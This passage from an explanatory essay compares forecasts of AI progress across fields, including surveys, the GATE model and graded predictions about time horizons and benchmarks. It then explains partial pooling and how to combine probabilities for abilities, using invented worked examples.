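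In 2025, Anthropic made the much bolder forecast that "powerful AI" would probably arrive by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The forecast therefore covers biology and writing as well as programming, but Anthropic published no separate evidence for each. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt credited the company for making a prediction at all, but gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. He wished Anthropic had also made predictions for the intervening period, so that outsiders could check its reasoning before the deadline.

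In her January predictions for 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave separate forecasts for METR's time horizon, other benchmarks, AI companies' revenue and public attention to AI, along with a small chance of extreme outcomes such as automated AI R&D. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, and she set her median at 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth. Because she forecast these separately, she didn't have to assume that coding would predict revenue. She could also see where she had gone wrong a year earlier, when she had been slightly too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

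### Models of the whole economy

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, starts with investment in computing power rather than the coding trend. This investment and better algorithms together determine the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. A production function like the one for reports and house inspections then combines these tasks with human labour, so tasks that AI can't do limit total output. The extra output pays for more chips, which allow more automation.

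Epoch AI's GATE model represents differences between fields by assuming that some tasks take more computing power to automate than others. Progress therefore slows as the last tasks are automated, a slowdown that is missing when forecasters simply extend the coding trend. But the model doesn't specify what the tasks are, so it can't be used to predict whether AI will automate accountancy before nursing. It also barely accounts for delays caused by missing data or licensing rules, and users have to guess how much computing power would be enough to automate everything. Epoch AI offers the model mainly for exploring how such assumptions interact and doesn't treat its output as a forecast.

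### Surveys and interviews

Experts can take differences between fields into account when they answer surveys, but their answers depend heavily on how the question describes what they are asked to forecast. In the largest survey, in late 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

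Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. One plausible explanation for the 69-year gap is that people thinking about occupations picture particular ones, such as surgeon, and remember the hardest parts, while people thinking about tasks may picture a typical one. The survey a year earlier had given 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the date for occupations moved by 48 years between surveys. A forecaster should probably treat both figures as evidence that AI researchers have no stable view on the matter.

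For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a path in which AI first gets good at programming, then works more independently and finally does research. One thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Another group of four measured progress by time horizon, and expected AI to go from tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more.

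The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and recruited ten through personal connections or other participants' recommendations. Academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models and know how their colleagues use them, but they also work mostly on the tasks AI does best.

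Bengio and colleagues, whose safety report drew on more than 100 experts, thought that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically, and they gave no date. This range fairly describes expert opinion, but it doesn't help someone decide which fields to prepare first.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Several of these predictions can already be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The table includes some of their results alongside other forecasters'.

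| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025 | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI's yearly revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly low |
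| Survey of forecasters, 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% | Too high |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Horizon doubling every 170 days, or about 15 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours | Too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Probably too high |

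Coding forecasts have missed in both directions. Cotra revised her January forecast seven weeks later, after a single surprising model, and the revision now looks too large, although METR has also changed its tasks since then. According to Redwood Research, two models released in late 2025 also performed well above Greenblatt's expectations. Those two alone would not have changed his mind much, but Opus 4.6 soon followed, and he came to predict much longer horizons on software tasks that are easy to check. He still expected the horizon on such tasks to be only hours or days at 90% reliability, compared with months at 50%.

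Forecasts about AI's effect on research have been even less stable. Greenblatt thought AI might begin to speed up research substantially once it could reliably do month-long tasks, around 2029. METR's estimate came three years earlier, when AI could reliably do tasks of about a day. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that uplift in AI research was behind the scenario's schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI had helped at the start. One critic read their figures as putting uplift at only 17% of the predicted level. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues put AI's acceleration of progress five months ahead of the same schedule. Some of that swing must come from the difficulty of measuring uplift, since the scenario can hardly have been far too fast in February and too slow in November.

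The benchmark-based forecasts have been too high on real-world use. Naam found that the tasks AI finishes inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than *AI 2027* implied. Elon Musk made a well-known error of the same kind outside coding, saying almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that Tesla's cars were about a year from driving themselves. By contrast, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. So did the AI specialists in the same tournament, who put the chance of an Olympiad gold at 8.6%.

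Forecasts of AI are not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. People who extended benchmark trends predicted benchmark results reasonably well but predicted performance at real work badly. People who expected AI to remain unable to do a hard intellectual task were often wrong within a few years. A forecaster who moves all her dates in the same direction after each miss will keep overcorrecting. She would do better to decide in advance how much each kind of evidence should count for each field.

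### Partial pooling

Statisticians have a standard method for this, called partial pooling. They use it when they have many groups with little data on some of them, as when a school inspector estimates the quality of a school from only a few exam results. The estimate for each group is a weighted average of its own data and the average of all the groups:

estimate = *w* × field's own average + (1 − *w*) × average across fields

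*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of measurements in the field, σ² is the variance of a single measurement around the field's true value, and τ² is the variance of the true values between fields. The weight on a field's own data is large when the forecaster has many measurements, when each one is precise, or when the true values vary a lot between fields.

Both mistakes in forecasting from coding are extreme cases of this formula. If τ² is zero, all fields are alike, so *w* is zero and the forecaster ignores what she knows about the field itself. If τ² is very large, *w* is close to one and she ignores every other field, even when she has only one unreliable measurement of the field she is forecasting.

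Suppose a forecaster wants to know how fast AI is improving at handling insurance claims. All the numbers in this example are invented. In the fields that researchers have measured, including coding, the time horizon doubles three times a year on average, and the variance between fields is 1. For claims handling, she has only two rough measurements, of one and two doublings a year, so the field's own average is 1.5. The variance of a single measurement is 2. The weight is then:

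*w* = 1 / (1 + 2/2) = 0.5

Her estimate is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3, or 2.25 doublings a year. The table compares this with the alternatives and shows how long the horizon would take under each to grow from half an hour to eight hours (four doublings).

| Method | Weight on own data | Doubling time | Half an hour to eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across fields only | 0 | 4 months | 16 months |
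| Partial pooling, two measurements | 0.5 | 5.3 months | 21 months |
| Partial pooling, eight measurements with the same average | 0.8 | 6.7 months | 27 months |
| Own data only | 1 | 8 months | 32 months |

The method also gives the variance of the estimate, which with two measurements is 1 / (1/τ² + *n*/σ²) = 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is an 80% chance that the true rate is between about 1.3 and 3.2 doublings a year, so AI would need between 15 months and three years to reach eight hours. Reporting only the 21-month estimate would leave out most of this uncertainty.

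Pooling growth rates across fields doesn't remove the differences in their levels, so the forecaster should still start from the half-hour horizon measured in claims handling. She can then use the lag formula to calculate how far claims handling is behind coding. For a field where nobody has measured the level either, she can pool levels separately, preferably on a logarithmic scale because horizons differ by large factors.

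The hardest part is choosing which fields to pool, which is a milder form of the reference class problem. In METR's 2025 comparison, time horizons for most computer-based work doubled between two and six times a year, but the horizon for Tesla's driving software doubled only 0.6 times a year. Including driving in the pool lowers the average and greatly increases τ², the variance between fields. For a forecast about insurance claims, a pool of computer-based work is probably more suitable. With more data, the forecaster could let the expected rate depend on the properties that make coding easy to train on, such as automatic checking, and pool only the variation that those properties don't explain.

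She also has to avoid overstating *n*, because two scores on one benchmark share its faults and so count for less than two independent measurements. Researchers have measured trends in only a handful of fields, so her estimate of τ² is little better than a guess. She can try several values and see whether her decision changes. In the example, lowering τ² from 1 to 0.25 reduces the weight to 0.2 and shortens the forecast from 21 months to about 18, which may not matter to an insurer.

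### Separate questions and the slowest task

Partial pooling requires data on each field, and forecasters can collect some of it by asking more specific questions. Respondents who are asked "When will AI match human experts?" must each decide which experts count. Forecasters could instead ask separately about insurance claims, tax returns and research proposals: what share of a fixed set will the best AI complete to a professional's standard by the end of 2027, and by the end of 2028? With answers for two dates, they can distinguish a field that started late from one that is improving slowly. If they include coding, they can also check whether people who predict it well are better than others at predicting the other fields.

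An automated researcher needs many abilities at once, so for a target like this the forecaster also has to combine the forecasts for each ability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of AI matching the best researchers by the end of 2027 is 95% for coding, 85% for running experiments, 70% for interpreting results and 50% for choosing directions. If the four are independent, the chance of all four is about 28%. If they depend entirely on the same underlying progress, it is 50%, which is the maximum because the chance of all four can't exceed the chance for choosing directions alone.

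Anyone who thinks an automated researcher will probably arrive in 2027 must therefore give at least even odds that each ability it needs will exist by then. A forecaster who gives those odds for coding but has no view on choosing research directions doesn't yet have a forecast for research. She may decide that some abilities aren't strictly necessary, since an AI with mediocre judgement could compensate by running far more experiments. In that case she should lower the standard for judgement in her question and say how much extra computing power she is assuming.

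The list of abilities may also omit the one AI will take longest to acquire. If the forecaster gives a 20% chance that some unlisted ability will hold AI back past 2027, her range of 28% to 50% falls to between 23% and 40%. The last row of gaps in Lifland and Jurkovic's table also allows for unlisted obstacles, with estimates ranging from 3 months for Jurkovic to almost 15 for FutureSearch. To choose this probability with more confidence, she could check older forecasts of automation, in radiology or driving for example, and count how often anyone had listed the obstacle that caused the longest delay.
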